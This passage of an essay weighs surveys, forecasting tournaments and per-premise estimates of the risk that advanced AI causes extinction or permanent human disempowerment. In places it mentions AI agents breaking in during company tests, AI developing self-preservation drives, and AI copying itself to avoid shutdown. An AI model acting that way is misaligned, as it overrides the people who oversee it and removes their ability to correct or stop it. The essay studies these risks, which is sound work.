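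The adoption figures partly support both sides. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, and at least 700 million people use leading systems every week. But in the United States, reported use ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. The totals also include people who only ask a chatbot for a recipe, so they don't show that businesses have reorganised their work. Still, slow adoption offers little protection against failures at an AI company before it releases a system. The break-ins of 2026, for example, happened during companies' tests.

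Later in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and may lose control of the result. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that such AI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement is about whether that will happen, which the history of electricity can't settle. Electric motors couldn't do research or run a factory, so Narayanan and Kapoor also go beyond what has been tested when they apply that history to machines that could.

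### Does extrapolating need less justification?

Going beyond a field's findings seems easier to defend than contradicting them, but those findings then offer less support. The chemists who announced cold fusion had to explain why decades of measurements by physicists were wrong. Szilard had no such results to explain away, but he also had no experiment to support him until the discovery of fission.

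How much support a premise loses by going beyond established findings depends partly on how far it goes and partly on whether anyone understands why the observed pattern holds. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because they know what causes them. Nobody has a comparable theory of how quickly AI improves, so METR's trend is a much weaker guide to the distant future.

The claim that AI will never be able to overpower humanity is also about conditions nobody has tested. Without findings to rely on, a person has less reason for a credence close to either 0 or 1. That makes it easier to defend the claim that the risk isn't negligible, and harder to defend the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain. But a lack of findings doesn't make every untested idea as likely as not. Szilard was right that a chain reaction was possible, but the reactions in his patent wouldn't have produced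 one.

The later premises of the AI risk argument also tend to be harder to test than the earlier ones. Researchers can measure how fast AI is improving and study the aims of today's systems. But they can judge what a superintelligence would want only by assuming that AI has improved far beyond anything they have studied, and they can judge whether people could stop it only by also assuming something about its aims.

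Yudkowsky answers that some distant outcomes are easy to predict. A beginner who plays the best chess program can't guess its moves, but can be sure of losing. He is right about chess, where both players start with the same pieces. In a conflict with AI, people would start with control of the power stations, factories and computers the AI runs on, and nobody has tested how much intelligence it would take to overcome that advantage.

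## What surveys say AI researchers believe about existential risk

Nobody can yet test what a superintelligence would do, but AI researchers can say in surveys what they expect. Someone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously is dissenting from the field if nearly all researchers rule a catastrophe out, but if they are divided, the field has no shared view to reject.

### The survey of 2,778 authors

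Since 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have run four large surveys of AI researchers. For the third, in 2023, they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and paid those who took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, about 15% responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers.

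Each respondent received one of three questions at random. The most general was how likely progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The second question added "within the next 100 years", and its median was also 5%. The third covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%.

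The third number should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered each question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Mentioning a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, as mentioning an invasion of Poland did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. A small shift in opinion can also double the median, because few people give answers between 5% and 10%.

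About 68% of respondents thought AI that outperforms people at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. But 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

### The survey of December 2024

Grace's group ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business paper Portfolio, the group sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

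The median answer to the general question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When the researchers combined all three versions, which 1,489 people had answered, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. At the other end, a quarter gave 1% or less, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

The median doubled because about half of respondents now gave 10% or more, up from fewer than half in 2023. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, so the doubled median is not evidence that researchers became twice as worried.

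Respondents were also split on what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Many more were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information (83%) than about powerful AI with the wrong goals (46%).

### Do sceptical researchers know the arguments?

Researchers who dismiss the risk may never have encountered the arguments for it. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% (111 people) responded, two-thirds of them academics.

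He asked respondents how well they knew terms including instrumental convergence, the usual argument that an AI system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only its name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want, or knew only its name.

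Respondents who knew more about AI safety were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the overall relationship was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

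Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety than from disagreement. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about safety, which would produce the same link between familiarity and concern. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents didn't recognise "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI.

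He also gave each respondent a short passage to read. Some got a warning about AI, such as an extract by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and others got a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the passages weren't statistically significant. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but Russell's argument should have changed more minds if ignorance were the main obstacle.

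The answers tended to fall into two groups. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we could switch it off and that others exaggerate the danger. People who expected AI to develop its own drives tended to reject both claims. So a worried person and a sceptical researcher who disagree about several premises may have only one underlying disagreement, about whether AI will be a tool or have drives of its own.

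About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently hold both views if they think the risk is real but smaller than the most worried people claim.

### Signatures and public warnings

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and many other researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Its single sentence states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could have signed it.

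Hinton and Bengio returned to the subject in September 2026 with twenty co-authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), they argue that AI could soon automate most AI research, and that people might then lose control of systems more capable than themselves. They name human extinction as an extreme result, but they call the possible effects uncertain and give reasons why the worst might not happen, such as AI speeding up safety research too. They think the possibility is serious enough for governments to act urgently, but they don't say that catastrophe is likely.

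Some researchers at the leading companies have gone further. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

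These statements have the same problem as a list of famous mavericks, because nobody knows how many researchers declined to make such a statement. Irving gave his estimate in a series of filmed interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

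### Researchers who think the risk is small

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1%. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is a few organisations controlling AI, because AI will come to filter nearly all the information people see. His estimate is not unusual, since a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey answered 1% or less.

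Other critics object to the emphasis on extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculation about the distant future distracts from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Some of Field's respondents made similar points, and one said the pressing danger was unethical companies, not an evil AI. Other respondents doubted the technical premises. One thought neural networks could never produce AI with general abilities, and another complained that people were naively extending lines on a graph.

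In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question, which supports the view that most of them have other priorities. Portfolio points out that a researcher can think a risk is far from negligible and still worry more about something else. But someone who firmly believed in a 10% chance of human extinction would probably mention it first, so many of the 10% answers may be loosely held. The survey's response rate was only 4%, so its sample may also have been quite different from the one that gave the 10% answers.

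In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, but 38% thought the main danger of the next ten years was people misusing AI, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* Just over half said it would take a fundamental breakthrough to build AI that can match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

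The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number. This third group is easy to overlook because people who decline to estimate don't affect the median.

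### Who answers, and what they mean

Who answers a survey can greatly change its results. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. If worried researchers were much more likely than others to answer the AI Impacts surveys, the true median could be far below 5% or 10%.

AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that its 2023 survey didn't mainly attract researchers who were already worried about AI. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else, 5%, so a group of especially worried respondents can't have produced that figure. Some sceptics may still have stayed away on purpose.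 In 2024, twelve people who declined to take part explained why, and two said they wanted to avoid what such research might lead to, such as more support for slowing AI down.

The answers of people who had hardly thought about the subject ease worries about selection bias, but they are less reassuring about expertise. If someone who can't remember considering the question gives the same estimate as colleagues who have studied it, that estimate may not reflect any special knowledge.

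People may also say 5% when they mean something much smaller. In one experiment, researchers first told people the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to give the chance of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the chance is tiny would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that it knows of no other experiment that has found this effect. That defence is reasonable, but the experiment is worth repeating with AI researchers.

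People introduce further errors when they repeat survey results. Aaron Scher of MIRI said on TVW that the median AI researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the survey question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and AI Impacts warns that respondents may assign only a small part of their probability to literal extinction.

Definitions of catastrophe vary even more between surveys. In an MIT study, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that $100 billion in losses was enough to count as one, and a single hurricane can do that much damage.

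### How much is the average worth?

Large samples help only if people's errors are independent, as in Lewis's example of guessing the sweets in a jar. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n answers is about as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between the 1,489 answers were only 0.1, together they would carry about as much information as 10 independent answers. Nobody has measured the correlation, but it could easily be that high. In 2023 only about 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Many of the others have probably picked up their views from a few well-known people, such as Hinton or LeCun.

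Skill in machine learning is also relevant to only some of the premises. It should help a researcher judge how capable AI will become and how training will affect its aims, but not whether governments would ban a dangerous system or how much control over an economy people would hand to machines.

The answers are inconsistent even on capabilities. In December 2024 the median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. But when asked when machines could take over every occupation, respondents gave a median date of 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are.

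### Which claims depart from the field?

The surveys are too rough to show whether the risk is 5% or 15%, but they can indicate roughly how unusual an opinion is. The table compares the three strengths of the risk claim with the December 2024 answers, using the same illustrative probabilities as before.

| Claim | Chance of catastrophe | Respondents who gave at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is not negligible | 0.1% | At least 75% |
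| The risk is substantial | 10% | 51% |
| Catastrophe is nearly certain | 95% | At most 13% |

The last figure follows from the overall mean of 18.2%. The 25% of respondents who answered between 10% and 25% contribute at least 2.5 points to that mean, and the 26% who answered 25% or more contribute at least 6.5. That leaves 9.2 points. Each 1% of respondents who answered 95% instead of 25% would add 0.7 points, so at most 13% of respondents can have answered 95%. The true share is probably much smaller, because this calculation assumes that everyone else gave the lowest answer in their range.

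Someone who says only that the risk isn't negligible therefore agrees with most of the researchers who answered, and someone who puts it below 0.1% disagrees with them. Non-response could weaken this result, but about 760 published researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, so some of the field considers the risk substantial, whatever the people who didn't answer think.

Hanania concludes from the spread of answers that the field can't agree on anything. That is roughly true of whether the risk is substantial, since respondents split almost evenly on whether it reaches 10%. People on either side of that question aren't dissenting from a consensus, and they can't settle it by appealing to expert opinion.

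A few experts are nearly certain of an existential catastrophe, including Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, but most researchers think it far less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their thesis concerns what happens if someone builds a superintelligence with current methods, which AI Impacts didn't ask about. Even so, the gap remains large. For example, a researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe overall and a 50% chance that someone builds such a system can't consistently put the risk above 20% if someone does.

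## Experiments that ask forecasters about each premise

The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers for one overall number, so they can't show which premise the sceptics reject. A few smaller studies asked about each premise separately and about the conclusion, so we can check whether doubts about the premises combine as the chain rule suggests.

### Carlsmith's reviewers

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own credences for his six premises. Most were philosophers or worked on AI risk. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%.

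Soares gave the highest answer, rearranging the argument into three premises and assigning them 85%, 95% and 95%. The table shows the other eleven reviewers' figures in per cent.

| Reviewer | Capable AI by 2070 | Strong incentives | Safe systems much harder | Over $1 trillion of damage | Humanity loses power | That is a catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
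| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | under 1 | under 0.1 | under 0.001 |
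| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Median | 65 | 80 | 57.5 | 65 | 50 | 85 | 2 |

The six median credences multiply to about 8%, four times the median overall answer. The two numbers differ because the sceptics rejected different premises. The philosopher David Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both ended up at 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance to AI this capable by 2070, but thought great damage was almost certain if the first three premises held. The reviewer gave 90% to the capable AI and 10% to the damage.

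A very low credence barely affects the median for a premise, but it sharply lowers the overall answer of the person who gave it. All six reviewers whose overall answer was 2% or less gave at least one premise 20% or less, while the other five gave every premise at least 40%. If the reviewers had ranked in the same order of scepticism on every premise, the same person would have given the median each time, and the two numbers would have matched.

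As in the discursive dilemma, both sides can claim the reviewers' support. For every premise, most of those who answered gave at least even odds, but most of the group thought a catastrophe very unlikely.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall answer was 65%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and raising six credences from 87% to 93% each would close a gap of this size. He may also have been counting catastrophes that the premises leave out. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, thought such cases would raise his own answer from 30% to between 35% and 40%.

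### Superforecasters and the same premises

Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In 2022 the company Good Judgment, which sells their forecasts, asked 21 of them, ten of whom it classed as AI experts, to review Carlsmith's report. The 21 first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. The group gave its final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for the study.

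| | Median when working alone | Final median |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI by 2070 | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 13.5% | 5% |
| That is a catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median overall answer | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith in the first three premises and much less confident in the last three. Their final medians imply about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does over a trillion dollars of damage, but only a 0.5% chance that humanity permanently loses power. They seem to have expected people to recover even from a very costly failure.

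Deferring to the forecasters on only some of the premises could raise or lower Carlsmith's estimate. It would double to about 10% if he took their numbers for only the first three premises, and fall to about 0.1% if he took them for only the last three. He is least willing to defer on the sixth premise, because whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is largely an ethical question, and a good record of predicting events is weak evidence of good judgment about ethics.

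When the superforecasters worked alone, the product of their median estimates for the six premises was about three times their median overall answer, much as it had been for the reviewers. By the final round, the product was 0.2%, a fifth of the overall answer of 1%. Both numbers concern the same six premises, so the gap comes from the method. The forecaster with the median estimate for one premise may not have the median estimate for the next, so the product of the medians can be higher or lower than the median overall answer.

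Good Judgment also asked each forecaster about the multiple-stage fallacy, specifically whether multiplying their six credences gave a very different number from a direct estimate, and in which direction. In the first round, most forecasters gave an overall answer close to the product of their own premises, which suggests that multiplying made little difference for them. But one forecaster whose premises multiply to 0.4% gave an overall answer of 15%, and another whose premises multiply to 0.007% answered 5%. A third gave two overall answers, 20% and around 0%. Nobody gave an overall answer far below the product, so the few exceptions go in the direction Yudkowsky would expect. People who have just multiplied six numbers may also find it hard to ignore the result when making a direct estimate.

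Good Judgment asked the superforecasters a differently worded question, which assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities across most intellectual work, would exist by 2070. They gave a much higher number, a 6% chance that losing control of this AI would lead to extinction or drastically limit humanity's future by 2200. Most of the difference between 6% and 1% comes from the question. The forecasters gave AGI by 2070 only a 40% chance, so their 6% amounts to about 2.4% without assuming AGI by then. The later deadline also allows another 130 years for something to go wrong.

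### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after seeing these results. Few of the superforecasters' written arguments persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers without good arguments, especially on distant events, where their record is less proven. He had also already allowed for some disagreement, since he knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did.

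The last reason is sound as far as it goes. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made Carlsmith more worried, lower ones should make him less worried. But the size of the change depends on what he expected. Suppose he thought there was an 80% chance that their numbers would be lower than his. His average credence after seeing the results has to equal his credence beforehand, so if the two possible changes are a fall of d and a rise of u:

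0.8 × d = 0.2 × u

The fall should then be only a quarter of the rise that he would have made if their numbers had been higher.

His first reason is weaker, as he partly recognises. Good forecasters may do well because they weigh considerations well, rather than because they think of ones that others miss. Their written reviews could then look unimpressive even if their estimates were good.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

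In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, held a tournament to test whether argument would bring people's views closer together. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers made forecasts, exchanged reasons and revised their answers. Unlike Carlsmith's reviewers, they had to try to convince each other. Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, they could win money for persuading others and for predicting what other participants would say.

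According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. They disagreed most about AI, and very few participants in the tournament changed their minds. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten reports that the median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3% among experts and about 0.4% among superforecasters. The tournament counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction, so these estimates exclude futures in which billions survive but have lost control.

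Doubt about whether AGI will arrive explains only a little of the superforecasters' low estimate. In a follow-up survey, their median forecast of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. Like Good Judgment's group, they mainly had doubts about what would happen after AGI arrived.

Forecasters' estimates of when powerful AI will arrive depend heavily on how the question defines it. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a 13% chance to AGI by 2070, if AGI means AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. Good Judgment's group gave 40% to its version of AGI and 80% to the systems Carlsmith describes. Multiplying a probability from one study by a probability from another could easily produce a sixfold error from the first premise alone.

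Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. The arguments about these dangers have little in common, so part of the disagreement probably comes from differing views of how fragile civilisation is in general. If so, someone who disagrees with a superforecaster about all three dangers may partly be disagreeing about that one question each time.

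The tournament was a poor test of whether the arguments about AI persuade people who study them properly. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was worried about AI, wrote that he had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. He thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and found that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was mostly hype. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts also came disproportionately from effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously. About 42% of them had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

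Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and after reading McCluskey's account he lowered it only to 20–25%. He joked that he was following the experts and superforecasters, who hadn't deferred to each other either.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute scored them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

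| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

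The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, and our trust should shift towards them by something close to that factor. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives a much larger factor, about 65, but this would be right only if the four outcomes were independent. All four depended on the rapid improvement of language models, so anyone who underestimated that would probably have been wrong about all of them.

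The results also bear only on how capable AI would become. The superforecasters doubted much more strongly that capable AI would take power from humanity, which no test score can settle. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both expected too much from green technology, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between a participant's accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks. It also found that individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

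The superforecasters' record gives us less reason to accept their low estimate of AI risk than it seemed to in 2022, and more reason to expect AI to be capable. The record hasn't shown that people with high estimates are right about the rest of the argument.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute's next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, addressed the complaint that nobody had argued for long enough. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants, recruited in the spring of 2023, were split evenly between sceptics and people worried about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried participants were all experts, whom Open Philanthropy staff and people in effective altruism had suggested.

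The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the project's arguments weren't what had changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

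The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the groups disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond people at everything that matters, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

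The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought of the many large animals that died out when humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter objected that the institute's summary left out the worried group's own description of its position, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The omission matters because the two sides disagreed about which outcome needs an argument with many steps.

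Another commenter thought it was a very bad sign for a complicated argument if it failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. That is a fair point against anyone who is nearly certain, but the researchers chose these sceptics because they strongly disagreed, so the result can't show how forecasters in general would respond. If the superforecasters had been too confident that the world changes slowly, that mistake would have affected most of them.

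Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. The sceptics said real demonstrations would change their views more than theory would. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are demonstrations of a sort, so asking the same people again would be worthwhile.

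A related study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), found signs that the two sides want different evidence. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, such as whether AI would cause many deaths and governments would respond badly. The worried experts also cared whether researchers had managed to align AI. But only eight superforecasters rated the questions, so this is weak evidence.

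Both groups in the adversarial collaboration said they would change their forecasts considerably if their peers changed theirs. That is reasonable for each person, but it means eleven similar answers are far from eleven independent judgments.

### Different ways to combine the same answers

Going through the premises made the risk look higher with the reviewers' medians and lower with their means. The last two columns show the result of combining a group's answers in each way. The superforecasters' mean overall answer excludes the three who didn't give a single number.

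| Group and type of average | Premise by premise | On the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's reviewers, medians | 8% | 2% |
| Carlsmith's reviewers, means | 5% | 11% |
| Superforecasters working alone, medians | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters working alone, means | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Superforecasters' final answers, medians | 0.2% | 1% |

The means behave differently because people who worried about one premise tended to worry about others. The three reviewers who thought safe systems would be hardest to build also thought humanity most likely to lose power. One of them, the first anonymous reviewer, still answered only 2% overall because they gave a low credence to the premise about damage. But Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high credences to all six premises, so their overall answers were the two highest of the eleven and pull up the mean. Averaging each premise separately hides this pattern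 because it mixes their numbers with everyone else's.

Kokotajlo's 65% alone contributes about six of the 11 percentage points in the reviewers' mean. The mean is appropriate for someone who thinks each of the eleven reviewers is equally likely to be right, since even a one-in-eleven chance of a 65% risk is serious. Someone who thinks extreme answers are usually mistakes would prefer the median, which would be the same if Kokotajlo had answered 5%.

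Using the geometric mean of the probabilities avoids the conflict between the two routes, because the product of the premises' geometric means equals the geometric mean of the products. But it gives people with very low answers a lot of influence. The geometric mean of the eleven overall answers is about 0.7%, and it would be about 4% without the answers from Thorstad and the second anonymous reviewer.

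So only some of these averages support Yudkowsky's warning that going through the premises makes a risk look too small. Someone could report the same eleven reviewers as putting the risk at 0.7%, 2%, 5%, 8% or 11% without misquoting any of them.

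## Bundled unorthodox beliefs and the credibility of the rationalist community

Since the forecasts disagree widely, many people judge the AI risk claim partly by who makes it. Some of its earliest advocates came from the rationalist community, the network around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong. The community's best-known writers also reject common expert views about quantum physics, decision theory and cryonics. A critic can argue that people who disagree with experts on so many subjects probably have poor judgment, and that their warnings about AI therefore deserve less trust. This argument assumes that dissent on one subject is a sign of bad judgment on others. Psychologists have studied that connection in the general public.

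### What dissenters know

*Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest* (Dolan, 2022) describes five studies of American adults by Nicholas Light and four colleagues. In the first two, 3,249 people each gave their opinion on one of seven subjects, such as evolution, nuclear power or homeopathy, and rated how well they understood it. They then answered 34 true-or-false questions about science in general, such as whether all insects have eight legs. People more opposed to the scientific consensus tended to claim a better understanding but get fewer answers right.

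In the third study, 1,173 people could bet on scoring above average, and opponents of the consensus tended to win less money. Light and colleagues found a similar pattern for COVID-19 vaccination among 501 people in July 2020, and for measures against the disease among 695 people that September. They didn't find it for climate change.

Marginal Revolution's *Confidently Wrong* (2025) asks whether this is circular, since rejecting the consensus doesn't by itself prove that someone is ignorant. Light's test mostly avoids the problem because a person can oppose nuclear power and still answer its questions about insects correctly.

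A more serious objection is that many psychologists measure overconfidence by subtracting a person's test score from her rating of her own knowledge, which can mislead. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) shows how, using a study of 2,043 hospital visitors. The lowest-scoring quarter got about 35% on a quiz about COVID-19 and the highest-scoring quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their knowledge at around 7 out of 10, so subtraction makes the lowest scorers look the most overconfident. Yet when the visitors rated their certainty question by question, the lowest scorers were the least certain.

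McIntosh and colleagues therefore asked 537 people in Britain how confident they were of each answer. People who were more sceptical about COVID-19 knew less about the relevant science, but they were also slightly less confident (a correlation of −0.12). Very few participants were strongly sceptical, and 93% had received a vaccine, so the result may not hold for committed opponents.

McIntosh and colleagues list Light's work among the studies with flawed measures. That seems too harsh, since the opponents in Light's study rated their own understanding higher even before any scores were subtracted. The two results are also compatible, because a person may think she understands how a vaccine works and still be unsure of her answer to a question about viruses. But the evidence that dissenters know less is stronger than the evidence that they are arrogant about what they know.

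### Does one unorthodox belief predict another?

Each participant in Light's first two studies gave an opinion on only one subject, so the studies can't show whether people who reject one consensus also reject others. Research on conspiracy theories is more useful. In *Still very much dead and alive*, Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026) describe the finding that belief in one conspiracy theory predicts belief in others as one of the most reliable in the field.

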